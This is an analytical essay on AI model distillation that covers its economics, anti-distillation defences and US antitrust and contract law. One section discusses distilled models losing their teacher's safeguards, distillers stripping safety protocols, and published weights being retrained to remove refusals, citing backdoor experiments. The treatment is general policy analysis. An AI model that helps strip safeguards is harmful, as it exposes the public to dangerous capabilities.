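The economic objection to distillation is that it weakens developers' incentive to invest, whether or not it counts as theft. A developer has to recover the cost of its failed experiments as well as its successful ones. A distiller pays the API price, skips some of the experiments, and can then undercut the developer.

The evidence partly supports the argument that distillation weakens incentives to invest. A several-fold saving in computing power is large, and it goes to a company that took none of the original developer's risk. But a distiller needs a better model to learn from, and Epoch AI sees distillation mainly as a way to catch up, so the original developer still has the better model for a time. American companies also haven't visibly lost the will to invest. The US agencies say Chinese firms have been distilling American models since at least late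 2024, yet in April 2026 Epoch AI described a data-centre boom larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. Investment might have been higher still without distillation, but the boom suggests that any harm to incentives has so far been modest compared with the rewards investors expect.

A common reply to the charge of free-riding is that American developers also trained on other people's work. Beren argues that they distil from humans, through the experts whom data companies hire, while Chinese developers distil from American models. That comparison is weak because the experts agreed to the work and were paid for it. Text that developers scraped from the internet is a closer parallel. Toner lists trillions of words of it among the usual ingredients of a frontier model, and most of the people who wrote it never agreed to this use. A chatbot that answers questions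 about the news also competes for a newspaper's readers, which weakens the possible defence that a model trained on newspapers isn't a newspaper.

The reply makes it harder for developers to claim that training on others' work without permission is wrong in itself. But distillation could still discourage the developers whose models are copied, just as training on other people's work could discourage those people.

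Some Western developers also learn from Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its model Inkling. Kimi is open-weight, and the venture capital firm says Thinking Machines could lawfully learn from it, while GPT's and Claude's terms prohibit equivalent use. Those terms therefore most restrict companies that respect contracts. A Western startup that complies with them may learn from a Chinese model that itself learned from Claude.

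### Do safeguards survive?

Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, so abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons could spread without protection. It offers no test results for this claim. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillers can deliberately strip security protocols from the models they make, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

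A model trained on another model's outputs could plausibly lack the original's safeguards. It learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training data contains refusals, and a rival that collects answers to coding questions will collect few refusals. The backdoor experiments in *Inherited or Learned?* suggest that safeguards could pass through text too, if the rival collected the relevant examples and wanted to keep the safeguards.

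The outcome therefore depends mostly on the company that trains the student model. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude write acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. A company that can do this can also train a model to refuse help with weapons. It would have to choose whether to do so even if it had developed the dangerous abilities itself, though distillation may let a careless developer acquire them sooner. If that developer publishes the model's weights, users can retrain the model to remove any safeguards.

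### What do the defences cost honest users?

Many developers now hide their models' reasoning, partly because it makes good training data. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) tested training student models on answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which doesn't show its reasoning. A student that received substitute reasoning along with the answers scored 8.93 points higher on GSM8K and 6.40 points higher on MATH-500 than one trained on the answers alone. Hiding the reasoning therefore withholds useful training data, but a rival may be able to replace part of it. Meanwhile, honest researchers lose all access to the reasoning. According to Interconnects, prominent early research on reasoning built on Gemini's visible reasoning before Google hid it, probably for fear of distillation.

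Developers also look for suspicious patterns of use. The signs Anthropic describes include large numbers of similar requests aimed at one narrow ability. An outside evaluator running a large benchmark produces much the same pattern, and a startup testing a new product might too. Toner told the Senate that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate activity and hinder normal commercial use. Developers don't publish how many honest accounts they block, so it is unknown how often this happens.

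Identity checks also burden some of the same people. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, because distillers most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. The extra paperwork may be a minor nuisance for an established university, but a tester without an institution may find it harder to qualify, and one who wants to see how the model treats an ordinary customer can no longer stay anonymous.

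It might be fairer to leave users alone and identify copied models after their release. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Identifying the Origin of Black-Box Large Language Models*, embed a marker in a model's weights. After further training, marked versions of Llama and Llama 2 still gave the response that identifies them 98% of the time. The method suits models stolen or adapted without permission, but it wouldn't catch a distiller, whose student model learns from text and never receives the marked weights.

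The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to subtly alter a model's responses when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful to the distiller. This is the most troubling defence for evaluators. An evaluator wrongly suspected of distillation would unknowingly test a degraded model and could publish false results about the real one. A business customer might also build on deliberately worsened answers. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that make outputs less useful to distillers without degrading service for legitimate customers, but that depends on correctly identifying which users are distillers.

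A developer could prevent much of rivals' training on its outputs by closing its API and offering its best model only through its own products. According to Interconnects, no leading developer will risk that soon, because the API is too important to its business. Closing the API would also cut off every application company that depends on the model, including those that have never trained a model themselves.

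## When does US antitrust law make a firm deal with its rivals?

American courts seldom order a firm that acts alone to supply a competitor. A rival that loses its supply usually has to show that a monopolist gave up money by ending a profitable arrangement. The law is much stricter when competitors agree not to supply someone. As far as the public knows, each frontier developer has so far acted alone in cutting off rivals, but developers have begun to share information about suspected distillers.

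### Four cases that built the duty

The rule that a firm may choose its customers comes from *United States v. Colgate* (1919). Colgate announced the prices it wanted dealers to charge and refused to supply those who charged less. The government prosecuted it for an illegal agreement with its dealers. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the charges because the indictment described no agreement, only a manufacturer deciding for itself whom to supply. The Court made an exception for firms that mean to create or maintain a monopoly, which later plaintiffs could use to challenge refusals to deal.

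In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled against a firm that had refused to deal with its rivals. Otter Tail sold electricity to households in hundreds of towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some towns decided to run their own electricity systems, the company refused to sell them power wholesale or to carry power from other suppliers over its transmission lines, which the towns could not practically replace. The Court held, by four votes to three, that Otter Tail had illegally used its control of the lines to protect its retail business. Otter Tail argued that it would lose customers if it helped the towns. The Court answered that, under the Sherman Act, a firm is supposed to keep its customers through better service and lower costs.

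Ten years later a telephone case produced the standard test for an essential facility. MCI wanted to sell long-distance service to businesses in competition with AT&T, but its customers' calls had to begin and end on local networks that AT&T owned. AT&T refused some of the connections. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1983), a federal appeals court in Chicago required a plaintiff to show four things:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
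2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI met the test because AT&T could have made the connections without harming its own service. But the appeals court rejected some of MCI's other complaints and ordered a new trial on damages. The jury had set damages at $600 million, which antitrust law automatically triples.

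In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), one company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and a competitor owned the fourth. They sold a joint six-day ticket for years, until the larger company withdrew after a dispute over how to divide the revenue. The smaller company tried to put together a replacement and offered to buy the larger one's lift tickets at full retail price, but the larger company refused. The Supreme Court upheld a jury's verdict against the larger company. Because it had turned away sales at its own asking price without a convincing business reason, the Court inferred that it was willing to lose money for a while to weaken its competitor.

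### *Trinko* and *linkLine*

The Supreme Court became much more cautious in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). Verizon owned the local telephone network in New York, and a 1996 federal law required it to share parts of the network with rivals. A law firm that bought its telephone service from AT&T complained that Verizon had deliberately filled rivals' orders badly. The Court held that this was no antitrust violation, even if it broke the telecommunications rules. A later appeals court opinion, available as FindLaw's *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc*, quotes the three reasons the Court gave for caution:

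- Forced sharing may reduce the incentive to invest, for the monopolist, the rival or both.
- Courts would have to set prices, quantities and other terms, which they do badly.
- Making competitors negotiate with each other may help them to collude.

The Court also distinguished the earlier cases. The ski company had cooperated voluntarily and then stopped, whereas Verizon had shared its network only because the law required it to. Otter Tail already carried power for some customers and refused the same service to others, while Verizon had never sold the disputed parts of its network to the public.

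These distinctions help a company that buys access to a model through an API, because the developer sells that access voluntarily, to thousands of customers, at a published price. The second reason for caution is also weaker than it was for telephone networks, since a court could start from the developer's price list. The court would still have to decide how much scarce computing capacity the rival should get.

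*Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) addressed whether a monopolist that supplies its rivals must leave them room for profit. AT&T sold wholesale capacity to independent internet providers and competed with them to serve households. The providers complained of a margin squeeze, in which a high wholesale price and a low retail price leave a rival unable to cover its costs. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that if AT&T had no antitrust duty to supply the providers, it had no duty to supply them at a price they preferred. AT&T's retail price was lawful unless it was below cost and AT&T could expect to recover the losses later.

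The same reasoning would apply to a developer that sells both API access and a coding tool. Suppose a heavy user needs $150 worth of API access a month, and the developer sells that user its own tool for $100. A startup that buys access at the published price loses at least $50 a month on that user if it matches the offer. Under *linkLine*, the startup has no claim over this price squeeze unless the developer had a duty to supply it, or is selling its tool below cost with a realistic prospect of raising prices afterwards. This rule would apply to a complaint about the price difference between OpenCode and Claude Code.

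### The narrow reading

Lower courts have mostly read *Trinko* as confining *Aspen Skiing* to its facts. An influential example is *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), written by Neil Gorsuch, who later joined the Supreme Court. While developing Windows 95, Microsoft gave outside software companies a way to connect their programs to it, then withdrew that access. Novell, which then owned the WordPerfect word processor, said the withdrawal delayed its product and helped Microsoft's competing Office programs. The appeals court required Novell to show that the companies had an earlier voluntary and presumably profitable course of dealing, and that Microsoft was willing to give up short-term profit for an anticompetitive end. Novell failed to show the second, because the evidence suggested that Microsoft expected the change to increase its overall profits immediately through higher sales of Office.

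The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled similarly in *FTC v. Qualcomm* (2020). Qualcomm makes modem chips for phones and owns patents that competing chips also need. It licensed the patents to phone makers but refused to license rival chipmakers. A trial judge ordered it to license them, and the Ninth Circuit reversed that order. The court allowed an exception under *Aspen Skiing* only where a firm ends a voluntary and profitable arrangement, its only conceivable purpose is to sacrifice short-term benefits for later profits from excluding competitors, and it already sells the product to similar customers. The exception did not apply because Qualcomm had moved to licensing phone makers for immediately higher profits and treated all rival chipmakers alike.

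In January 2026 the same court decided *AliveCor v. Apple*. AliveCor sold an app feature that used heart-rate data from the Apple Watch to warn people of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 2018 Apple introduced a new algorithm for measuring heart rate during exercise and stopped sharing the old algorithm's data with app developers. AliveCor's warnings became unreliable, and it withdrew the feature. Around the same time Apple launched its own heart-rhythm feature. For the purposes of the case, Apple did not dispute that it had monopoly power over heart-rhythm apps on its watch. AliveCor also had records of Apple employees recognising that changes to the algorithm could harm competitors' features.

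AliveCor still lost. It did not argue that the *Aspen Skiing* exception applied, so it had to show that the data was an essential facility. The Ninth Circuit recognises that doctrine and uses almost the same four conditions as *MCI*. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Apple's own feature did not use the old data, and Apple shared the data its feature did use with AliveCor. AliveCor wanted the old data to build something better. The court held that a monopolist does not have to supply whatever would help a rival make a better product.

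Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are based in California, so a court there may well apply these precedents to them. Under *AliveCor*, a startup would find it hard to win access to an older model that the developer's own tools no longer use, if the startup can buy the newer one. A startup would have a better argument if the developer kept its best model for its own coding tool. The startup would still have to show that no other company's model was an adequate substitute, which is difficult while several developers sell similar ones.

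The opinion also weakens the comparison between a coding startup and the internet calling service in Hovenkamp's satellite example. The judges cited Hovenkamp's point that a competitor raises a free-riding problem when it needs the defendant's help to build a product it cannot build alone. A calling service already works and needs the satellites only to reach its customers. A coding tool built on Claude gets much of its ability from Claude, so Anthropic could say that the startup wants help building its product. The startup could reply that it pays the full published price for that help, which AliveCor did not claim to have done for the old data.

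### Testing the rule on an API cut-off

Suppose a developer with monopoly power sells API access to a coding startup for $10 million a month. Serving the startup costs $6 million, leaving a profit of $4 million. The developer then closes the account but keeps selling the same model to everyone else. The startup can show that the earlier arrangement was profitable and that similar customers still have the access it lost. It is harder to show that the developer sacrificed profit, because that depends on what happens after the account is closed.

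| After the cut-off | Immediate change in monthly profit | Short-term sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|
| The computing capacity stands idle and the startup's users go to other suppliers | Down $4 million | Yes |
| The developer sells the capacity to other customers at the same price | None | No |
| The capacity stands idle, but many of the startup's users buy the developer's own tool, which brings in $5 million of profit | Up $1 million | No |

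Only the first case satisfies *Novell*. Even in that case, the Ninth Circuit would ask whether excluding a competitor was the developer's only conceivable purpose. The developer could cite worries about distillation or misuse, and a startup would have to disprove them. If Anthropic needed Windsurf's capacity for other partners, as it said, that dispute would belong in the second row.

The third case shows a weakness in the narrow reading. The developer gains more at the startup's expense than in the other cases, but the rule protects it because the gain comes quickly. Hovenkamp makes the same criticism of the case law in general. He argues that the refusals most likely to exclude competitors are the least likely to meet the courts' requirements of proof. In his view, judges are really concerned that a duty to share will discourage investment, but their test does not measure that effect. He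 would let plaintiffs challenge a refusal that harms competition in a second market, such as applications, under the more familiar rules on tying, which apply when a seller makes buyers of one product take another. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that competitors had lost access to an appreciable part of the second market, but not that the monopolist had lost money.

The requirement of an earlier arrangement also favours developers that never serve likely competitors, since they have no arrangement to end. A developer that sells to everybody and later cuts off its rivals takes a legal risk, so a cautious lawyer might advise being selective from the start. Vetted-access programmes like the one for Claude Mythos 5 are already selective, though for a different reason.

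### The broader reading

Jonathan Kanter, who ran the US Justice Department's antitrust division from 2021 to 2024, reads the law as more favorable to plaintiffs. In *Antitrust for the AI Era* (2026), he relies on three appeals court decisions.

*Viamedia v. Comcast* (2020) is the closest of the three to an API cut-off. Comcast controlled exchanges through which cable companies in Chicago and Detroit sold regional advertising, and it gave them access only if they hired Comcast instead of its competitor Viamedia to handle their advertising sales. The court rejected Comcast's argument that *Trinko* had ended claims based on a duty to deal with rivals. It listed features that Viamedia's complaint shared with *Aspen Skiing*, including a long, voluntary relationship, a sudden reversal at a monetary loss, and a refusal to sell at retail price what the defendant sold to others.

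The court also refused to end the case merely because Comcast could suggest a legitimate business purpose, since weighing that purpose against the harm to competition required evidence. This could matter a great deal to a startup. The best evidence about a developer's spare capacity or motives is in the developer's own records, which a startup can demand if its case survives the first stage. But a coding startup would find it hard to match one item on the court's list, that Comcast had aimed its conduct at its only competitor in the market, because there are several important coding tools.

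In *Chase Manufacturing v. Johns Manville* (2023), a dominant seller of industrial insulation allegedly threatened to stop supplying distributors that bought from a new competitor. The trial judge applied the strict test for refusals to deal with rivals. The appeals court, which also decided *Novell*, said this was the wrong test because the threats were aimed at customers. Conditions on supply, including AI developers' clauses that bar customers from competing with them, raise different legal questions from a plain refusal to deal.

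In *Duke Energy v. NTE* (2024), Duke, an electricity monopolist, allegedly used several tactics at once to keep a new power station from winning a city's business, including offering the city a discount and obstructing the station's connection to the grid. Duke wanted the court to test each act separately. The court said it must consider the conduct as a whole, at least where a plaintiff alleges a complex campaign that does not fit the usual categories.

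Kanter would extend this approach by first asking where a company's power comes from, what threatens that power, and what the company has done to repel the threat, and only then turning to the formal elements of a claim. For a frontier developer, this might mean examining contract terms, pricing, slow service and account closures together.

The two readings conflict less than this suggests. The *AliveCor* judges also cited *Viamedia* and *Duke Energy* when they said that courts apply a specific test to conduct that clearly belongs to a recognised category. A startup that lost only its API account would probably face the test for a refusal to deal, especially in California. If the developer had also slowed its requests, undercut its price and pressed other companies not to serve it, the startup could reasonably ask a court to judge all of this conduct together. Even then, Kanter's three cases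 support only letting its claims proceed, because each revived claims that a trial judge had thrown out and none found the defendant liable.

### Why joint refusals are different

The idea of an essential facility comes from *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), in which an association of 14 railroads had bought up the bridges, ferry and terminals that every line needed to cross the Mississippi at St. Louis. About ten other railroads served the city and depended on these facilities. The Supreme Court ordered the association to admit any railroad as a member on fair terms, and to let non-members use the facilities on terms as close to equal as possible. Such an order requires less planning by a court than a duty imposed on a single firm, because the court can use the members' own terms as a standard.

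*Associated Press v. United States* (1945) went further. The Associated Press was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared news. Its rules barred members from selling news to outsiders and made it very hard for a member's competitor to join. The Supreme Court found the rules illegal because competing newspapers had combined to deny their rivals an important advantage. Other news agencies existed, and some newspapers managed without the Associated Press, but the government did not have to prove that the service was indispensable.

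Plaintiffs challenging a joint refusal therefore do not have to show an earlier course of dealing or a sacrifice of profit, which are the hardest parts of a case against a single firm. The reasons for caution in *Trinko* are also much weaker here. One was that forced dealing might lead competitors to collude, but in a boycott they are already acting together. A joint refusal also prevents a startup that one developer turns away from going to another.

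Plaintiffs must first prove an agreement. Courts then condemn some agreements between competitors automatically, or "per se", without considering justifications. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court reserved automatic condemnation of boycotts mainly for groups with market power or exclusive access to something competitors need. An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to exclude a startup might meet that test, given their combined share of API spending.

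Safety would be a weak defence. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, describes an engineers' association that banned competitive bidding because, it said, price competition would make buildings and other works dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a trade could not exempt itself by calling competition unsafe. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, which fall largely on people outside any transaction, but a company's lawyers could not rely on that.

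### Sharing information about distillers

Developers can share information about a threat without agreeing to deny anyone access. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A year later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three developers were using the Forum to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service. *Progress Update*, also from the Forum, says the Forum's system ensures antitrust compliance.

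*Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925) suggests that developers may be able to warn one another about fraud. Cement makers had told one another about building contractors who ordered more cement than a job needed to profit from prices set in advance. The Supreme Court allowed the exchange, partly because the makers wanted to protect themselves from fraud and had not agreed what to do with the information. A warning from Anthropic to OpenAI that someone has used one payment card to open hundreds of fake accounts looks similar. OpenAI can check its own records and decide for itself how to respond.

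The risk grows if a warning leads automatically to a ban. If every member agreed to close any account that another member reported, a startup wrongly suspected by one developer would lose access to every member's models. That would be close to a boycott, even if the members' goal was to stop distillation. Because the no-competing clauses cover more than distillation, members would also need to keep reports of copying separate from complaints that a customer had become a competitor.

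There is little official guidance on when competitors may collaborate. US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on the subject in December 2024 and asked for views on a replacement in February 2026, according to the American Action Forum. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that ten days after the news about distillation, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies must not run "afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". Just Security calls fear of antitrust law a central reason developers do not work together more on such risks. But the developers had already begun to cooperate on distillation without an exemption, so the evidence is mixed.

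Members of Congress have proposed a limited antitrust exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in July 2026. Schiff's summary of the same name (2026) explains that companies could share information and help one another against covered threats, including distillation by foreign adversaries. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action, and boycotts would remain illegal. A similarly worded June amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would make a company prove that it had acted in good faith and only for the permitted purpose. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that supporters had also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill.

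The proposal would make warnings safer but would not resolve one difficult case. If three developers notify the government and then jointly close the accounts of a suspected Chinese distiller, they are taking coordinated action against a covered threat, but they are also jointly refusing to supply a competitor.

In a survey for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption for agreements to slow the release of new capabilities, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not name the respondents it quoted, but their caution is notable because an exemption would benefit large companies.

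### Similar terms adopted separately

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have all used clauses against building competing models, so a startup might suspect that they had coordinated. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), a cinema in suburban Baltimore accused the major film distributors of coordinating after they all refused to give it new films on first release. The Supreme Court held that parallel refusals, even by companies that know what the others are doing, do not prove an agreement. Each distributor had its own commercial reason to prefer cinemas in the city centre.

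Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a plaintiff must also describe facts that make an agreement plausible before it can demand the companies' internal documents. Courts look for conduct that would make little sense for a company acting alone, or for signs that competitors communicated. The no-competing clauses provide little evidence of either. A developer has reason to keep rivals from training on its model whatever other developers do, and the clauses differ in scope. Cooperation through the Frontier Model Forum gives developers an opportunity to agree on terms, but that is weak evidence by itself. The evidence would be much stronger if developers all switched to identical wording at the same time, soon after meeting to discuss which customers to exclude.

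### The September 2026 lawsuit

*Buist v. Anthropic* raises the question of when public statements become an agreement. In the suit, consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of making a pact to slow AI development. The plaintiffs filed it in federal court in northern California on 18 September and asked for triple damages and an injunction (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, who they argue would get less for their money (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

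The complaint treats an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an offer. On 12 September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down together and suggested that the government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for certain safety conversations. The leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

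Competitors can form an illegal agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the Supreme Court accepted that film distributors had conspired when each went along with the same proposal, knowing that the others had received it. But executives can publicly agree that an industry should slow down without committing their companies to do it, and the law generally protects joint appeals to the government for regulation. The plaintiffs accept that the companies may lobby for rules or for an exemption. Lehane's statement is probably more useful to the plaintiffs than the exchange of public praise, because it points to private work among competitors. However, work on safety need not include a promise to slow down.

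Stan notes that the complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses. If the judge finds the alleged agreement plausible, the plaintiffs could seek such documents, including records of what the companies discussed in the weeks before the essay. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of a ruling, and the agreement remained an allegation.

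## Can a developer lawfully ban customers from building competing models?

A developer with a no-competing clause sells access on the condition that the customer doesn't build a competing model. Even if a court would let the developer refuse to sell, it may decline to enforce this condition or find that it breaks competition law. Enforcement looks doubtful, at least for bans on training with a model's outputs, and no developer appears to have sued a customer over such a ban. The competition case against no-competing clauses is stronger than the case against refusing to sell, but a plaintiff would still have to show that the developer has market power.

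### Who owns what the model writes?

Peter Henderson, who teaches computer science and public affairs at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, who teaches law at Stanford, make a detailed case against enforcement in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). They accept that most API customers have probably made a contract. American courts generally enforce terms that a user clicks to accept, as Claude's users do when they open an account. Courts are less likely to enforce terms that a website merely posts. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge held that Meta's terms did not bar a company from collecting public Facebook and Instagram posts without logging in.

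Banning customers from building competing models is legally difficult because a developer owns so little of what it sells. A traditional software licence rests on copyright. The owner lets the customer copy the program on certain terms, and a customer who breaks them can infringe the copyright. But the US Copyright Office requires a human author. If a user asks a model for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the model chooses the rhymes and the words, so in the Office's view copyright does not protect the poem. A creative prompt might qualify, but the user would own the copyright. Anthropic and OpenAI have in any case assigned their rights in outputs to the customer.

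A dispute over Westlaw, a legal research service, suggests what copyright would have added. Westlaw publishes summaries of court rulings, and a startup used them to train a competing tool. In 2025 a federal judge in Delaware rejected the startup's defence of fair use, the exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the appeals court also ruled against the startup, but stressed that this was not a generative AI case. The claim relied on the summaries having been written by human editors, so a developer could not bring the same claim over answers that its model wrote.

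### Does copyright law displace the contract?

Without a copyright, the developer has to sue for breach of contract, which is a matter of state law. Federal copyright law pre-empts, or displaces, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and it can do so even when the material has no copyright protection. Otherwise, state-law claims could restrict the use of facts and ideas that Congress left free for everyone. Henderson and Lemley expect courts to treat machine-written text the same way, though no court had decided the point when they wrote.

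Appeals courts disagree about whether contract rights can be equivalent to copyright. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a company sold telephone listings on disc with a licence that barred commercial use. The appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence against a buyer who resold the listings online, reasoning that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it. Many courts follow that ruling, which would probably allow a developer to enforce a ban on training competing models.

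The appeals court in New York reached the opposite result in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius publishes song lyrics that fans transcribe, but it doesn't own the songs. Genius claimed that Google had broken the site's terms by copying the transcriptions into search results. The court held that copyright law displaced the claim, because Genius was trying to control copying, which is a copyright owner's right.

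Henderson and Lemley consider this almost identical to distillation, but the resemblance seems looser to me. Google showed the lyrics to readers, whereas a distiller trains on a model's answers and may never show them to anyone. A developer could therefore argue that it objects to a particular use, not to copying. Henderson and Lemley think that argument might keep some other terms enforceable, such as a ban on impersonating real people.

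Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco gave a broader reason for pre-emption in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X, formerly Twitter, sued a company that collected and sold public posts. X did not own the posts and had only a licence from its users to display them. Alsup found that X's claims conflicted with the purposes of copyright law because they would have let X exclude others from material it didn't own, override their right to make fair use of it, and restrict information that Congress had left open to all.

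Henderson and Lemley think all three objections apply to a ban on training competing models. But Alsup said he was not concerned with "an arm's length contract between two sophisticated parties", so a startup that clicked to accept standard terms could use his reasoning more easily than a large company that negotiated its own API agreement.

Alsup also ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) that training a language model on copyrighted books was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair use. Critics consider it hypocritical for a developer to benefit from such a ruling while forbidding others to train on its own model's text. *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* (Jenkins 2026) jokes about a cat that reports another for fishing "while standing on the same pier". The charge of hypocrisy is stronger as a policy argument than as a legal one, because Anthropic's customers have promised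 not to build competitors with Claude, while the books' authors had no contract with Anthropic. Under *ProCD*, customers would still be bound by that promise even if their use of the text were fair use.

### What could a developer recover?

Contract damages compensate the developer for its own loss, which would be hard to measure. Suppose a customer trains a rival model on a developer's answers and sells $12 million worth of access to it in a year. If half of the buyers would otherwise have bought from the developer and half from a third company, the developer lost $6 million in sales. If the customer could have built a similar model from other data six months later, only the first six months of lost sales count, or about $3 million. If serving those buyers would have cost the developer half of that, its lost profit is $1.5 million. Each step depends on a guess about what would have happened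 without the breach, and a court can reject a claim it finds too speculative. Henderson and Lemley also argue that a developer that claims no ownership of the outputs may struggle to show that the customer's use of them caused it any injury.

A company can train a rival model on a developer's outputs without ever agreeing to the developer's terms. Users post a model's answers online, and others collect them into public datasets. *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, describes two other ways to obtain such data. A service that forwards customers' requests to Anthropic's API could keep records of the exchanges, or individual users could sell their own records through a browser plug-in. Anthropic could still pursue the intermediary, because its business terms also forbid helping someone else build a competitor, but a small intermediary might have little money to pay damages.

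Developers also have reasons to avoid a test case. A defeat could strengthen the pre-emption doctrine and encourage more distillation. A victory could hurt them too, because many websites now forbid AI training in their own terms, and a ruling that such terms are enforceable would help those websites sue AI developers. Henderson and Lemley suspect this is why Google has not sued the companies that reportedly scrape YouTube.

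### Why closing the account works better

A developer can close a customer's account without first proving ownership, damages or even a valid contract term, and the customer then has to decide whether to go to court. Henderson and Lemley doubt nearly every other remedy, but they accept that cutting off access is effective for closed models.

Closing the account may also improve the developer's legal position if the customer comes back. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the main US law against hacking, and courts once applied it to people who had only broken a website's rules. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with permission to use a computer doesn't violate the Act by using it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer that trains a rival model is therefore unlikely to be violating the Act. A company that returns under false names after a ban is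 easier to pursue. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court covering California found that a company had violated the Act by continuing to access Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it.

But a ban doesn't recover the answers a customer has already collected, and it works best against companies that use their own names, which are usually not the ones developers fear most. Anthropic could cut off Windsurf and OpenAI because it knew which accounts were theirs. The Chinese distillers it accused in February 2026 had used thousands of fraudulent accounts, and a company willing to do that can open more.

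### The case for enforcement

*Shadow Derivatives*, an essay in the online edition of the *Texas Law Review*, also criticises developers' contracts but gives a fair account of the argument for enforcing them. Businesses regularly use contracts to divide up things that intellectual property law leaves unowned, such as confidential know-how. Companies that buy AI services are often experienced negotiators, and courts are rightly reluctant to release them from terms they agreed to. Some courts have enforced similar terms. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), an appeals court upheld a software licence that banned reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made.

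There is also an economic argument for enforcing these bans. In *ProCD*, the company charged ordinary consumers less than businesses, and the ban on commercial use kept businesses from buying the cheaper version. A developer can similarly charge application companies a price that doesn't include the value of the model's answers as training data. If courts refused to enforce any limit on training, the developer might raise prices for everyone or reveal less of what its model can do. Either change would also hurt customers that had no plan to train a model.

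*Shadow Derivatives* nonetheless argues that courts should look harder at contracts that substitute for intellectual property. According to the essay, developers combine several terms to get much the same control that ownership would give them. These terms define the customer's output narrowly, reserve every right not expressly granted, claim all improvements to the service, and forbid customers to train competing systems. The essay proposes that judges ask whether the contract gives exclusive control over something the law left free, whether the customer could see and value what it gave up, and whether enforcement would undermine the limits of copyright.

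A ban on training does badly on the first and third of those tests but fairly well on the second. The essay's main example is a bank whose transaction data improve a vendor's fraud detector, which the vendor then sells to the bank's competitors. The bank can't observe what the vendor's model has learned from the data, whereas a startup that wants to train a model can read the ban before it signs and estimate what the outputs would be worth. The consent problem the essay describes therefore applies more to developers learning from their customers than to bans on training.

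### Has anyone sued?

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had asked a court for damages or an injunction over its terms of use. Developers have since complained about distillation mostly in public statements and letters to officials, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in February 2026.

In a June 2026 letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic also accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had yet detected. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, cite an expert who accused Anthropic of using litigation to protect a monopoly, but they mention no lawsuit. Some disputes may have stayed private, since Anthropic's standard business terms send most disputes to arbitration. Arbitration decisions are usually confidential and don't bind later courts.

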